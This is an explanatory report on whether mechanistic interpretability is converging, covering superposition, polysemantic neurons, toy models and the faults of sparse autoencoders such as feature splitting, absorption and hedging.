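# Is mechanistic interpretability converging, or finding ever more complexity in models?

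## What would a complete understanding of a network be?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. An automatic training process, not an engineer, sets the weights, which are the numbers that determine what those operations do. The people who build a network therefore know how it was made but may not know how it works. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the full ambition as a complete specification of the network's computation, possibly as explicit as pseudocode.

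The name "mechanistic interpretability" also covers more modest work. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how its meaning drifted until many papers applied it to any inspection of a model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a large survey of the field, sets a stricter test, requiring work to deal with internal components and to support claims about cause and effect by intervening on them.

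In one sense, a complete description of every network already exists, because anyone with the weights can compute any number inside it for any input. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that this doesn't make anyone feel they understand the network, because the description isn't compact. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short way to evaluate a Go position, so a network that plays Go well is hard to summarise.

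*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding more practically, as the ability to use knowledge about a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to reach other practical goals such as more precise control. The reference to mechanisms matters because a copy of the network would predict its behaviour perfectly without explaining it. An elegant diagram also falls short of this definition if it doesn't help anyone predict what the network will do. By extension, a complete understanding would let someone say, for any input, what the network will do and which internal steps will produce it.

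### The parts of a language model

Nearly all the language models discussed in this report are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all the layers communicate through it. A last set of weights converts the final vector into a score for every token that might come next.

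Attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers do the processing. Attention heads move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much to draw on each earlier token, then copies some of the information there into the current position's stream. In the prompt "the capital of Italy is", a head might carry something about Italy forward to the word "is". MLP layers work on each position separately. Each layer consists of many neurons. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and adds its contribution back to the stream.

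A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96 layers, each with attention and an MLP. Elhage and colleagues began with much smaller models, which had at most two layers and no MLPs. They left out MLPs because they had had much less success in understanding them, and they called the omission a major weakness of their work.

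A network's weights are fixed once training ends, while its activations, the numbers its parts produce on a particular input, change with every prompt. Much of the field's trouble arises because activations are easier to look at than the weights that produce them.

### Features, circuits and how to test for them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses. The standard early example is a curved edge at a particular angle, which certain neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 respond to. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, and a person can read how it does so from its incoming weights, which favour wheels in the lower part of its field of view and car windows in the upper part.

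The words "and uses" are the most demanding part of the definition. A neuron may fire whenever a dog appears even if the network never uses it to recognise dogs. Researchers test for use by intervening on the network. In ablation, they remove or overwrite part of the network's activity and see how the output changes. They can set an activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to the value it had on some other input. The choice matters because zero may be a value the neuron never takes in ordinary use, and a network in a state it never normally reaches can fail for reasons unrelated to whether it uses that neuron for the task.

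Patching is a more targeted version. Bereska and Gavves illustrate it with two landmarks:

1. Run the model on a prompt about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome", and store the activations.
2. Run it on a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which it completes with "Paris".
3. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the stored value from the Colosseum run.
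4. See whether the answer changes. If it flips to "Rome", that activation carries the information about location.

This shows that the activation is sufficient to produce the answer. To learn whether it is necessary, the researcher patches in the other direction and checks whether the Colosseum answer breaks. The two tests give different results when a network has backups. If two heads can each supply the city, patching either one restores "Rome", but removing either one alone changes nothing. Later components can also partly compensate for a missing earlier one, so a part that matters may seem unimportant under ablation.

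Patching also can't detect what the two prompts have in common. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of swapping activations between a prompt about the capital of Italy and one about the capital of France. The swap can locate what makes the answer Rome rather than Paris, but not what makes the answer a city.

### Three hopes from 2020

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) set out the programme that most later work either builds on or disputes. It made three claims about neural networks. The first is that features are the fundamental units of a network, and that each corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer (in the simplest case, one neuron). The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study rigorously. The third, called universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different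 models and tasks.

"Zoom In" calls its claims "deliberately speculative" and offers them partly as advice about how to study networks. They are modeled on three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, and the third turned out to be badly wrong.

The evidence for the three claims was uneven. Olah and colleagues had seven separate arguments for the curve detectors. They generated images that made the neurons fire, rotated real images and watched the response pass from one neuron to the next, and worked out from the weights how the neurons could detect curves. They then set the weights of a replacement by hand, and it behaved much like the original. This is about as good as evidence in the field gets, but they still mentioned many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. They called their evidence for universality anecdotal.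 They had seen curve detectors, and a second family that responds to the boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four well-known vision networks.

They also reported that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, are an obstacle to understanding a network. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections. They suspected that the cause was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, and they hoped that someone would find a way to separate the features.

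If all three claims held, understanding a network would be a large but finite task. Researchers would list the features, trace the circuits, and apply most of what they learned to the next network. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table of visual features". They wrote that if universality mostly failed, the field would have to focus on a few socially important models "and hope they stop changing every year".

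### What would count as converging

A field converges when its results accumulate, so that each new network takes less work to explain than the last. Researchers can check this by measuring reuse, scaling and coverage, which needn't improve together. For example, a fact about edge detectors might hold in every vision network and still explain very little of what any of them does.

Reuse means that findings from one network hold in others. A clear success would be finding curve detectors in several networks with the same pattern of weights feeding them, layer by layer. Olah and colleagues set this standard but had not yet met it. Two networks that learn the same task through different circuits would be evidence against reuse. Bereska and Gavves therefore distinguish strong universality, in which the same features and circuits always recur, from weak universality, in which only the underlying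 principles recur. They read the evidence from small networks trained on a problem in group theory as favouring the weak version.

Reuse can be overestimated. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies will fire on many of the same photographs, even though they are importantly different features. Overall similarity scores can also overstate how alike networks are. When *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected these scores for distortions caused by the networks' width and depth, most of the reported global convergence disappeared, though networks still tended to agree about which inputs are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) then found agreement in the wider pattern of relations as well, but much less in exact distances. Whether networks "converge" evidently depends a lot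 on what one compares. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) also warns that "circuit" or "feature" may refer to different quantities in different papers, and in that case an apparent replication may not be a replication.

A method scales if it still works on larger models with a manageable amount of compute. Ordinary patching requires running the model again for each component tested, which is impractical with millions of components. Attribution patching estimates the same effects from gradients, the slopes used in training. Sharkey and colleagues say such approximations work well in practice, which is some evidence that interpretability methods can scale.

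A method can be applied to a large model without fully explaining it. Sparse autoencoders, for example, are second networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. When researchers substituted the output of one with 16 million entries for GPT-4's own activations, the model's predictions became as bad as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A method may also scale to a large model by answering an easier question. Attribution patching gives only a first-order approximation of the effect of replacing a component's activations, and nobody can be sure the approximation is good for the components that matter most.

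Coverage means that explanations account for a growing share of behaviour. Researchers usually judge a single circuit by its faithfulness, the degree to which the explanation matches what the network computes. A circuit would be strong evidence of progress if it reproduced the network's output on many individual prompts, including ones its discoverers had never tried. Matching the network only on average would be weak evidence, and Sharkey and colleagues report that some published circuits approximate average performance on a task well but individual prompts poorly.

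They also complain of "streetlight interpretability": researchers have picked tasks that are simple to define and study, so their successes are weak evidence that the methods would work on an arbitrary task. Even an explanation that accounts for all the observed behaviour may not be the only one that does. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour with zero error, and that a single circuit can support several valid interpretations.

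### Three things "more complexity" can mean

Reports that a network is more complicated than expected conflate three situations, which have very different consequences for whether the work of understanding it can be finished.

The complexity may be in the network itself. Lillicrap and Kording give the example of balloons. They are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns hold them, and there is a famous song about red ones. No short rule generates these facts. To produce sensible text about balloons, a network has to store them somehow, and to do the same for every topic it has to store many more, which better tools won't change.

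The complexity may also come from the tool. A researcher using a sparse autoencoder chooses the size of its dictionary, and a bigger dictionary yields more entries. Sharkey and colleagues note that a large enough dictionary would have one entry for each piece of data, although the network itself hasn't changed. The entries also depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on a model's general pretraining text tended to lack good entries for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-style text had them.

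Or the complexity may come from asking for a more exact explanation. One sentence can explain most of how a curve detector works: simpler curve detectors at similar angles excite it, and those at opposing angles inhibit it. It also has many small connections, and an account that included all of them might be many times longer and only slightly more accurate. Go seems harder to summarize, since Lillicrap and Kording think any short list of rules leaves out a lot that still matters. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point about theories of how networks learn by comparing them to maps, since a map at the full resolution of the world would be as big as the world and of little use.

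In principle, one can tell the three sources of complexity apart by changing one thing at a time. If a better tool gives a shorter account of the same network at the same accuracy, the extra length came from the old tool. If the account shrinks only when one tolerates more error, the extra length came from demanding exactness. Any complexity that remains after both changes is the best candidate for complexity in the network itself, though the next tool might reduce it further.

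## Why did researchers stop reading single neurons?

The 2020 programme started from neurons. In a talk that year, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah split reverse engineering into two steps, first correctly understanding all the neurons and then understanding the weights connecting them. The neurons have to come first because a weight means little unless you know what the neurons at either end respond to.

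Researchers had a reason to expect neurons to be the right units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that an MLP layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to line features up with neurons. The residual stream has no such special axes, because someone could rotate every vector in it, undo the rotation in the weights that read it, and get a network that behaves identically. It therefore makes more sense to ask what a single MLP neuron responds to than what a single number in the residual stream stands for. Even so, many neurons turned out not to line up with any feature.

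### The cat neuron and the car feature

The best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. Olah and colleagues generated images that excite the neuron and found separate things in them: the eyes and whiskers of a cat, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They concluded that the neuron was not detecting some unnoticed property that cats and cars share.

Olah and colleagues also found that InceptionV1 had a pure car neuron, but in the next layer the car feature seemed to spread over a number of neurons that mostly detected dogs. Since the network had already separated out the car feature before mixing it with others, they inferred that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". Their explanation was that mixing features frees neurons for other uses, and a later layer can still work out whether a car or a dog is present if the two rarely appear in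 the same place. This interpretation was based on a few neurons in one vision model, and researchers reopened it in 2026, but it shaped how the field thought about neurons for several years.

### Storing more features than there are dimensions

The superposition hypothesis generalises this idea. On this view, each feature has its own direction, and the directions overlap because there are more features than dimensions. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is active, others with overlapping directions appear slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely active. A feature for Martin Luther King, for example, would be inactive on most tokens because they have nothing to do with him.

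Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network to check this against. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. The input x is a list of n features. Each is zero with probability S, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then tries to reconstruct it:

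h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction assigned to one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ measures how far h points along each of those directions, b is a fixed adjustment for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss, which is the squared error on each feature multiplied by that feature's importance Iᵢ:

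L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

When the network has two dimensions for five features, how many it stores depends on how sparse the features are. When features are almost always active, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it stores four features as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network never does better than keeping as many features as it has dimensions.

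A smaller case shows why. Suppose that three features, for dogs, cars and violins, share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5. Leaving out b, and letting an active feature have the value 1, the network reads back the following:

| Active features | Dog, car, violin before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
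| Dog and car | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature active, all the interference is negative, so ReLU removes it and the reconstruction is perfect. With two active, the network identifies the right ones but at half their proper strength. With all three active, the directions cancel, which leaves the same vector as an input with no active features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that no method of reading the vector could tell those two inputs apart.

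Whether this matters depends on how often features are active together. If each of the three is independently active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on about 0.7% of inputs. If each is active 50% of the time, that rises to half of all inputs. The alternative to the triangle is to give two features a dimension each and always guess the average value for the third. The triangle's expected squared error is about a twelfth of the alternative's when each feature is active 5% of the time, but more than twice as large at 50%. The two arrangements have the same expected error when each feature is active exactly a third of the time.

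Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks do switch abruptly between these arrangements when the sparsity and importance of features change, and they compared the switches to phase changes in physics. Their networks also arranged features into triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, but they thought this geometry might be partly specific to the toy model. A network can also drop some features even when it lets others overlap. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which gives all features equal importance, distinguishes this partial representation from full representation.

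### How many features could fit?

Three directions in a plane overlap badly, but spaces with more dimensions have much more room. In d dimensions, only d directions can all be exactly perpendicular, but the number that can all be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d. A standard calculation with random directions shows that in 1,000 dimensions, at least 22,000 directions can all lie within 12 degrees of perpendicular to one another. In 2,000 dimensions, the same calculation gives more than 480 million.

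These figures overestimate how many features a network can use, because a network has to recover features from sums of directions. If 1% of those 22,000 features are active, 220 directions are added together in the same 1,000 numbers, and their small overlaps accumulate. Shi and colleagues note that separating each pair of directions does not by itself guarantee that the features can be recovered. If a single linear map has to read back every allowed combination, the number of dimensions needed grows nearly with the square of the number of features active at once. More elaborate decoding can reduce this to roughly linear growth, but each layer of a network can perform only simple operations.

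Elhage and colleagues derived a limit on the number of features in their own setting. When each feature is active a fixed share of the time, adding features also increases the number active at once, so the total can grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, far more slowly than exponentially. Ignoring a constant factor, their formula allows about 22 features per dimension if each is active on 1% of inputs, and about 145 if each is active on 0.1%. The limit is higher for rarer features, and many of the things a language model knows come up much less often than once in a thousand tokens. For example, Elhage and colleagues observed that models knew of some members of their team, who presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

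Networks also compute on features as well as store them. To test whether a network could do this in superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute value of every input feature. Computing this exactly takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. They gave 40 neurons 100 features. When the features were dense, each neuron handled a single feature. As the features became sparser, a few neurons began to handle several, and when each feature was active on 0.1% of inputs, every neuron was highly polysemantic. The network was then approximating absolute values for more than the 20 features it could have computed exactly.

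They worked out how one such network did this. Some of its neurons take in two features, A and B, with weights such as 2 and −½, and pass the result to A's output with weight ½ and to B's output with weight 2. When A is 1, such a neuron has the value 2, which adds the correct 1 to A's output but an incorrect 4 to B's. A second neuron then pushes B's output below zero, and the final ReLU sets it to zero. When B is −1, the first neuron adds the correct 1 to B's output and an error of only ¼ to A's. Someone who studied either neuron alone would have trouble saying what it was for.

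Theory suggests that computing outputs takes many more neurons than storing them. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Adler and Shavit about networks of fixed depth and certain families of yes-or-no tasks. A network with m neurons that can handle every task in such a family can compute at most on the order of m²/log m outputs. The number of dimensions needed to store outputs grows only with the logarithm of the number of outputs. For 1,000 neurons, ignoring constants, the limit on computing is above 100,000 outputs. The bound applies to whole families of tasks and not to any particular trained network, so it doesn't show how many features a real layer has, but it allows a hundred or more per neuron.

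### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, even though the directions remain perpendicular. Shi and colleagues review work in which random starting weights led several features to share one neuron in networks with enough neurons to separate them.

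Elhage and colleagues had hoped that someone might train a model without superposition, which would be useful for research even if it performed badly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Towards Monosemanticity*, going as far as allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons still weren't cleanly readable, which pointed to another, more troublesome cause.

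*Towards Monosemanticity* gives the example of a network with a single on-off neuron that has to predict the next token in four equally common contexts, each with a different right answer. If the neuron fires only in context A, the network gets A right but has to guess among three answers in the other three contexts, for an average loss of about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the network always has to guess between two answers, and the average loss is about 0.7. Training on next-token prediction therefore favours the neuron that fires in both contexts. So even if superposition is common in real networks, removing it wouldn't necessarily make neurons readable.

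In 2022, the evidence that superposition is common was indirect. Elhage and colleagues argued that their toy models reproduced several patterns seen in real networks, such as the mix of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons often found within a layer. In InceptionV1, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers, which fits the theory if higher-level features such as floppy ears are rarer than edges. They still thought it "very unclear" what else from the toy models would hold in real networks.

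### Rating neurons in language models

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues measured how interpretable the neurons were in a one-layer transformer language model with 512 MLP neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They were wary of judging a neuron only by the inputs that activate it most, because a neuron can respond to one kind of input at high activations and to several kinds at lower ones. They therefore divided the activation range into 11 equal intervals and sampled inputs from each.

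One author then scored the samples without knowing whether they came from neurons or from the latents of a sparse autoencoder, the tool the paper proposed as a remedy. The score reflected the annotator's confidence in an explanation, how specific the explanation was, and how well it fitted both the inputs and the effect on the model's output. Bricken and colleagues considered scores above 8 quite interpretable. The median latent scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the annotator couldn't form a hypothesis.

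The exercise covered only 412 intervals from 162 neurons and latents, all scored by one annotator. An automated test also favored latents over neurons, though by a smaller margin. Anthropic's model Claude read a description of each neuron or latent and predicted which tokens it would make more likely. Claude was right 58% of the time for neurons and 74% for latents, compared with 50% for guessing. The model studied was also tiny. A 512-neuron layer that processes general text may represent unusually many features per neuron, so the median of 0 is weak evidence about larger models.

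Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied a cruder test to far more neurons, all 307,200 in the older model GPT-2. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 passages that strongly activated a neuron, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of it. GPT-4 then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other text, and the score measured how well the predictions tracked the real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

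A neuron may score low because it has no short description or because GPT-4 failed to find one. GPT-4 certainly missed better explanations sometimes, since human explanations scored higher than its own, and its scores rose when it was asked to revise its explanations in light of counterexamples. Bills and colleagues listed high polysemanticity and concepts that people have no words for as possible reasons for failure. Their figure is better evidence of how much researchers could explain with short descriptions in 2023 than of how many neurons are understandable in principle.

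The high scores had problems too. Bricken and colleagues objected that mixing a neuron's strongest examples with random text mostly tests whether an explanation can tell large activations from zero. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied stricter tests to the same explanations. One checked whether a neuron fires on all the text that refers to the stated concept and on no other text. Another used interventions to check whether the neuron plays a causal role in how the model processes that concept. Even the explanations that GPT-4 rated with the most confidence had high error rates and little causal effect.

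### What this did to estimates of the difficulty

In 2020, researchers who wanted to explain a layer knew how many parts it had because they could count its neurons. If the superposition hypothesis is right, the parts are features, and there may be many times more of them than neurons. Nobody knows the number in advance, and researchers would have to find the features before starting on either of Olah's two steps. Better tools could make the search easier but wouldn't reduce the number of features, because the features would be part of the network itself.

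Elhage and colleagues suggested that real networks may be "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". Researchers would then need to explain the larger network, which nobody can inspect directly. For a big language model, they imagined breaking down the activations of millions of neurons on billions of tokens into perhaps a thousand times as many features as neurons. They saw this as a major engineering challenge, but thought a full list of features would be very valuable because researchers could check every feature for involvement in some harmful behaviour, while a partial list could always miss the one that mattered.

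Superposition also means that even if researchers had a complete list of features, they would still have to work out which connections between them mean anything. In the triangle example, the matrix WᵀW contains a −0.5 linking dogs to violins. That number is there only because the two directions share a plane, not because the network learned that dogs are evidence against violins. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call such connections interference weights. They came to see these weights as a central obstacle to moving from explaining single outputs to explaining how a model behaves in general.

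## Do sparse autoencoders find one fixed list of features?

If a network stores features in overlapping directions, listing them requires separating the directions without knowing in advance what they are. Since 2023 the usual tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose latents Bricken and colleagues found much easier to describe than neurons. But a latent may be easy to describe without being one of the network's own features. If the latents are the network's own features, different autoencoders trained on the same activations should find roughly the same ones.

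### How a sparse autoencoder works

Given an activation vector a from the model, an SAE tries to rebuild it from a few active latents. It works as follows:

1. The encoder computes a number for every latent. Each latent has its own direction, and the encoder measures how far a points along it, adds a fixed adjustment, and replaces negative results with zero: f = ReLU(E(a − b) + c).
2. The decoder multiplies each latent's number by a second direction belonging to that latent, then adds everything up to get a reconstruction: â = Df + b.
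3. Training adjusts the directions and the fixed adjustments to reduce a loss, which is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the latents' total activity: L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

Without the penalty, the SAE could spread every vector over thousands of latents, and nobody could interpret the result. Decoder directions usually have length 1, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions. Many newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents on each input, a design called TopK.

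Researchers don't specify in advance what the latents should mean. After training, they look at the text on which each one fires and try to describe it. They do choose λ or k, and the number of latents in the dictionary. Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind, has dictionaries of about 16,000 and about 65,000 latents for the same layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B, so at most one of the two sizes can give the exact list of a layer's features. Some dictionaries for other models have millions of latents.

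Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can find the right list of features when the features occur independently of one another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) made artificial activations from four such features, whose directions were perpendicular to one another in a 50-dimensional space. An SAE with four latents recovered all four features perfectly. Features in real text are rarely independent, and this causes most of the method's problems.

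### Larger dictionaries split latents

Bricken and colleagues noticed early on that a latent in a small dictionary often corresponds to several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which they called feature splitting. Their best example involves base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. A dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64 text, and a dictionary with 4,096 had three. One of the three fired on letters, one on digits, and one on strings that decode to ordinary text. The third puzzled them until they decoded the strings and saw that it reflected a real distinction they hadn't thought to look for.

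Chanin and colleagues found a simpler case in Gemma 2 2B, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". They don't consider this much of a problem. Both latents are easy to recognise, and whether one latent or two is more useful depends on the purpose.

A bigger dictionary can also split a feature where there is nothing finer to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025), who generated data from two round clouds of points in a 100-dimensional space, so the data had exactly two features. A dictionary with 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower total loss than the best dictionary with two, for penalty weights up to about 7. Makelov and colleagues also studied GPT-2 small on a task that requires tracking which of two names came first. The SAE spread this yes-or-no fact over at least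 ten latents, which fired on small, mostly separate groups of prompts with no evident theme.

Curved features, which a later section discusses, are another possible cause of splitting. The number of latents in a dictionary is a poor estimate of the number of features in a layer, because the training objective can reward extra latents even when every feature already has one.

### Absorption: how a general latent gets holes

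Splitting still leaves latents with correct descriptions, but a subtler failure occurs when one feature appears only alongside another. For example, whenever a model reads the word "short", it is also reading a word that starts with S.

Let w₁ and w₂ be perpendicular unit vectors representing the features "starts with S" and "short", respectively. When both features are present, the activation vector is w₁ + w₂. A share p₁₀ of inputs has only the first feature, and a share p₁₁ has both. Two latents can represent these inputs in two ways.

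The obvious way is to give each feature its own latent. When both features are present, both latents have activation 1, so the average total activity is p₁₀ + 2p₁₁. The alternative is to point the second latent's decoder along w₁ + w₂. That sum has length √2, so a direction of length 1 needs an activation of about 1.41 to reproduce it, and the first latent can stay silent. It does so if its encoder direction is w₁ − w₂, which gives 1 when only w₁ is present and 0 when both are. The average total activity is then p₁₀ + 1.41p₁₁. With p₁₀ = 0.3 and p₁₁ = 0.1, the two codes compare like this:

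| Input | Share of inputs | Separate latents | Merged second latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another word with S | 0.3 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| "short" | 0.1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Neither feature | 0.6 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Average total activity | | 0.50 | 0.44 |

Both codes reconstruct every input perfectly, but the merged one has a lower penalty. The penalty falls steadily as merging increases, so ordinary training can move gradually towards the merged code. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a version in which the decoder directions needn't have length 1. They call the result feature absorption, because the "short" latent has absorbed part of the job of the "starts with S" latent.

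TopK doesn't avoid the problem. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *C²R* that the merged code uses one active latent for "short" instead of two, which leaves room for another latent that can reduce the error. The problem also occurs, in a weaker form, when the narrow feature sometimes appears without the general one. When Chanin and colleagues made this happen 5% of the time, the general latent no longer turned off when both features were present, but its activation dropped from 1 to 0.67.

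The two features in this derivation are perpendicular, so there is no superposition. The missing activations come from the SAE's training objective, and it would be wrong to read them as a strange exception in the model's own concept of S. Shi and colleagues add that the proof covers only one family of codes, so it doesn't establish that the best possible dictionary always shows absorption.

### Looking for absorption in real models

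Chanin and colleagues chose a spelling task because its right answers are beyond dispute. They gave Gemma 2 2B a couple of examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then a new word to complete. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns from labelled examples, to identify the new word's first letter from the activations at that word's position. They then looked for the SAE latent that best matched each letter's probe.

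Most letters had one or two obvious latents, but these latents did not classify words as well as the probes did in any SAE. In SAEs with very few active latents, the letter latents tended to be precise but miss many words, while in SAEs with many active latents they tended to catch more words but be less precise.

One latent looked like a good detector of words that start with S, scoring 0.81 on a combined measure of false alarms and misses, where 1 is perfect. It fired on many S-words but not on "short". On that word, a different latent was active, one that fires on variants such as "short" and "SHORT". The second latent's direction overlapped only slightly with the direction a probe had learned for S, about a fifth as much as the first latent's did. But its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of information about the letter.

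An ablation confirmed that the model was relying on the "short" latent. Setting it to zero lowered the model's score for the correct letter, relative to the average for the other letters, by more than 6. No other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. After Chanin and colleagues removed only the part of the latent along the probe's direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

To see how common this is, they counted words that the probe classified correctly but for which no latent for that letter activated, while one other latent clearly carried more information about the letter than the rest. They found such cases in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Shi and colleagues report that the average rate for an SAE reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary width and sparsity.

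Chanin and colleagues think their count is too low because it leaves out words where several latents share the absorbed information and words where the main latent fires weakly. Shi and colleagues are more cautious. The count depends on three hand-set thresholds, comes with no estimate of false positives, and covers only first letters. So 0.35 shouldn't be taken as a general rate for SAEs, but the "short" example is hard to explain without absorption.

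Absorption matters because the usual way of checking a latent, reading the inputs on which it fires, can't detect it. For the S latent, the reader will see only words that start with S. Researchers can look for the S words that the latent misses, but nobody has a list of all the deceptive text on which a deception latent ought to fire.

### Hedging: what goes wrong in small dictionaries

Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, but smaller ones have a different fault. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has too few latents to give each correlated feature its own, training mixes those features together.

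To see why, suppose there is room for only one latent, which reads and writes along the same direction. With the numbers from the table, a latent pointing exactly along w₁ misses w₂ on a tenth of inputs, so the average squared error is 0.10. Tilting it about 17 degrees towards w₂ slightly increases the error on other S-words but reduces it on "short", and the average falls to 0.07. Minimizing reconstruction error is enough to cause this tilt, even without a sparsity penalty. If two features occur together less often than chance, training instead mixes a negative amount of the second into the latent.

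Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in language models by adding 64 new latents to a trained SAE and continuing training. If the old latents had been carrying bits of features that now had their own latents, the old latents' decoder directions should shift along those of the new latents by more than chance. This happened in every SAE tested. The effect was far stronger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case they added a single latent, which fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most was for "rel", the HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

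Changing the size of the dictionary therefore trades one fault for the other. But hedging may not always be a fault. Shi and colleagues observe that a network might itself merge correlated features, and a dictionary with merged latents would then describe it correctly. We would need evidence from outside the SAE to tell whether the network does this.

### Is any one dictionary the right one?

A dictionary could have all these faults and still approximate one true list of features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, whose results Shi and colleagues report. Leask's group calls units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic (impossible to break into smaller parts).

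A procedure called stitching tests whether a dictionary is complete by moving latents into it from a larger dictionary trained on the same activations. Latents that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary improved its reconstruction, and adding all of them cut the squared error by about 10%. The smaller dictionary had therefore missed some information altogether.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether latents can be broken into smaller parts by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. A meta-SAE with 2,304 latents explained about 55% of the variance in the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE, using around four latents per direction. Chanin and colleagues cite one example, in which a latent for Einstein breaks down into latents for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

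Neither test is conclusive. In stitching, whether a latent counts as new depends on where Leask and colleagues set the cut-off on a continuous scale of similarity. The meta-SAE finds regularities among decoder directions, but nobody intervened on its parts to see whether the model uses them. There's also good reason to expect compound latents whatever the model does, because the sparsity penalty is lower for one "red triangle" latent than for separate "red" and "triangle" latents.

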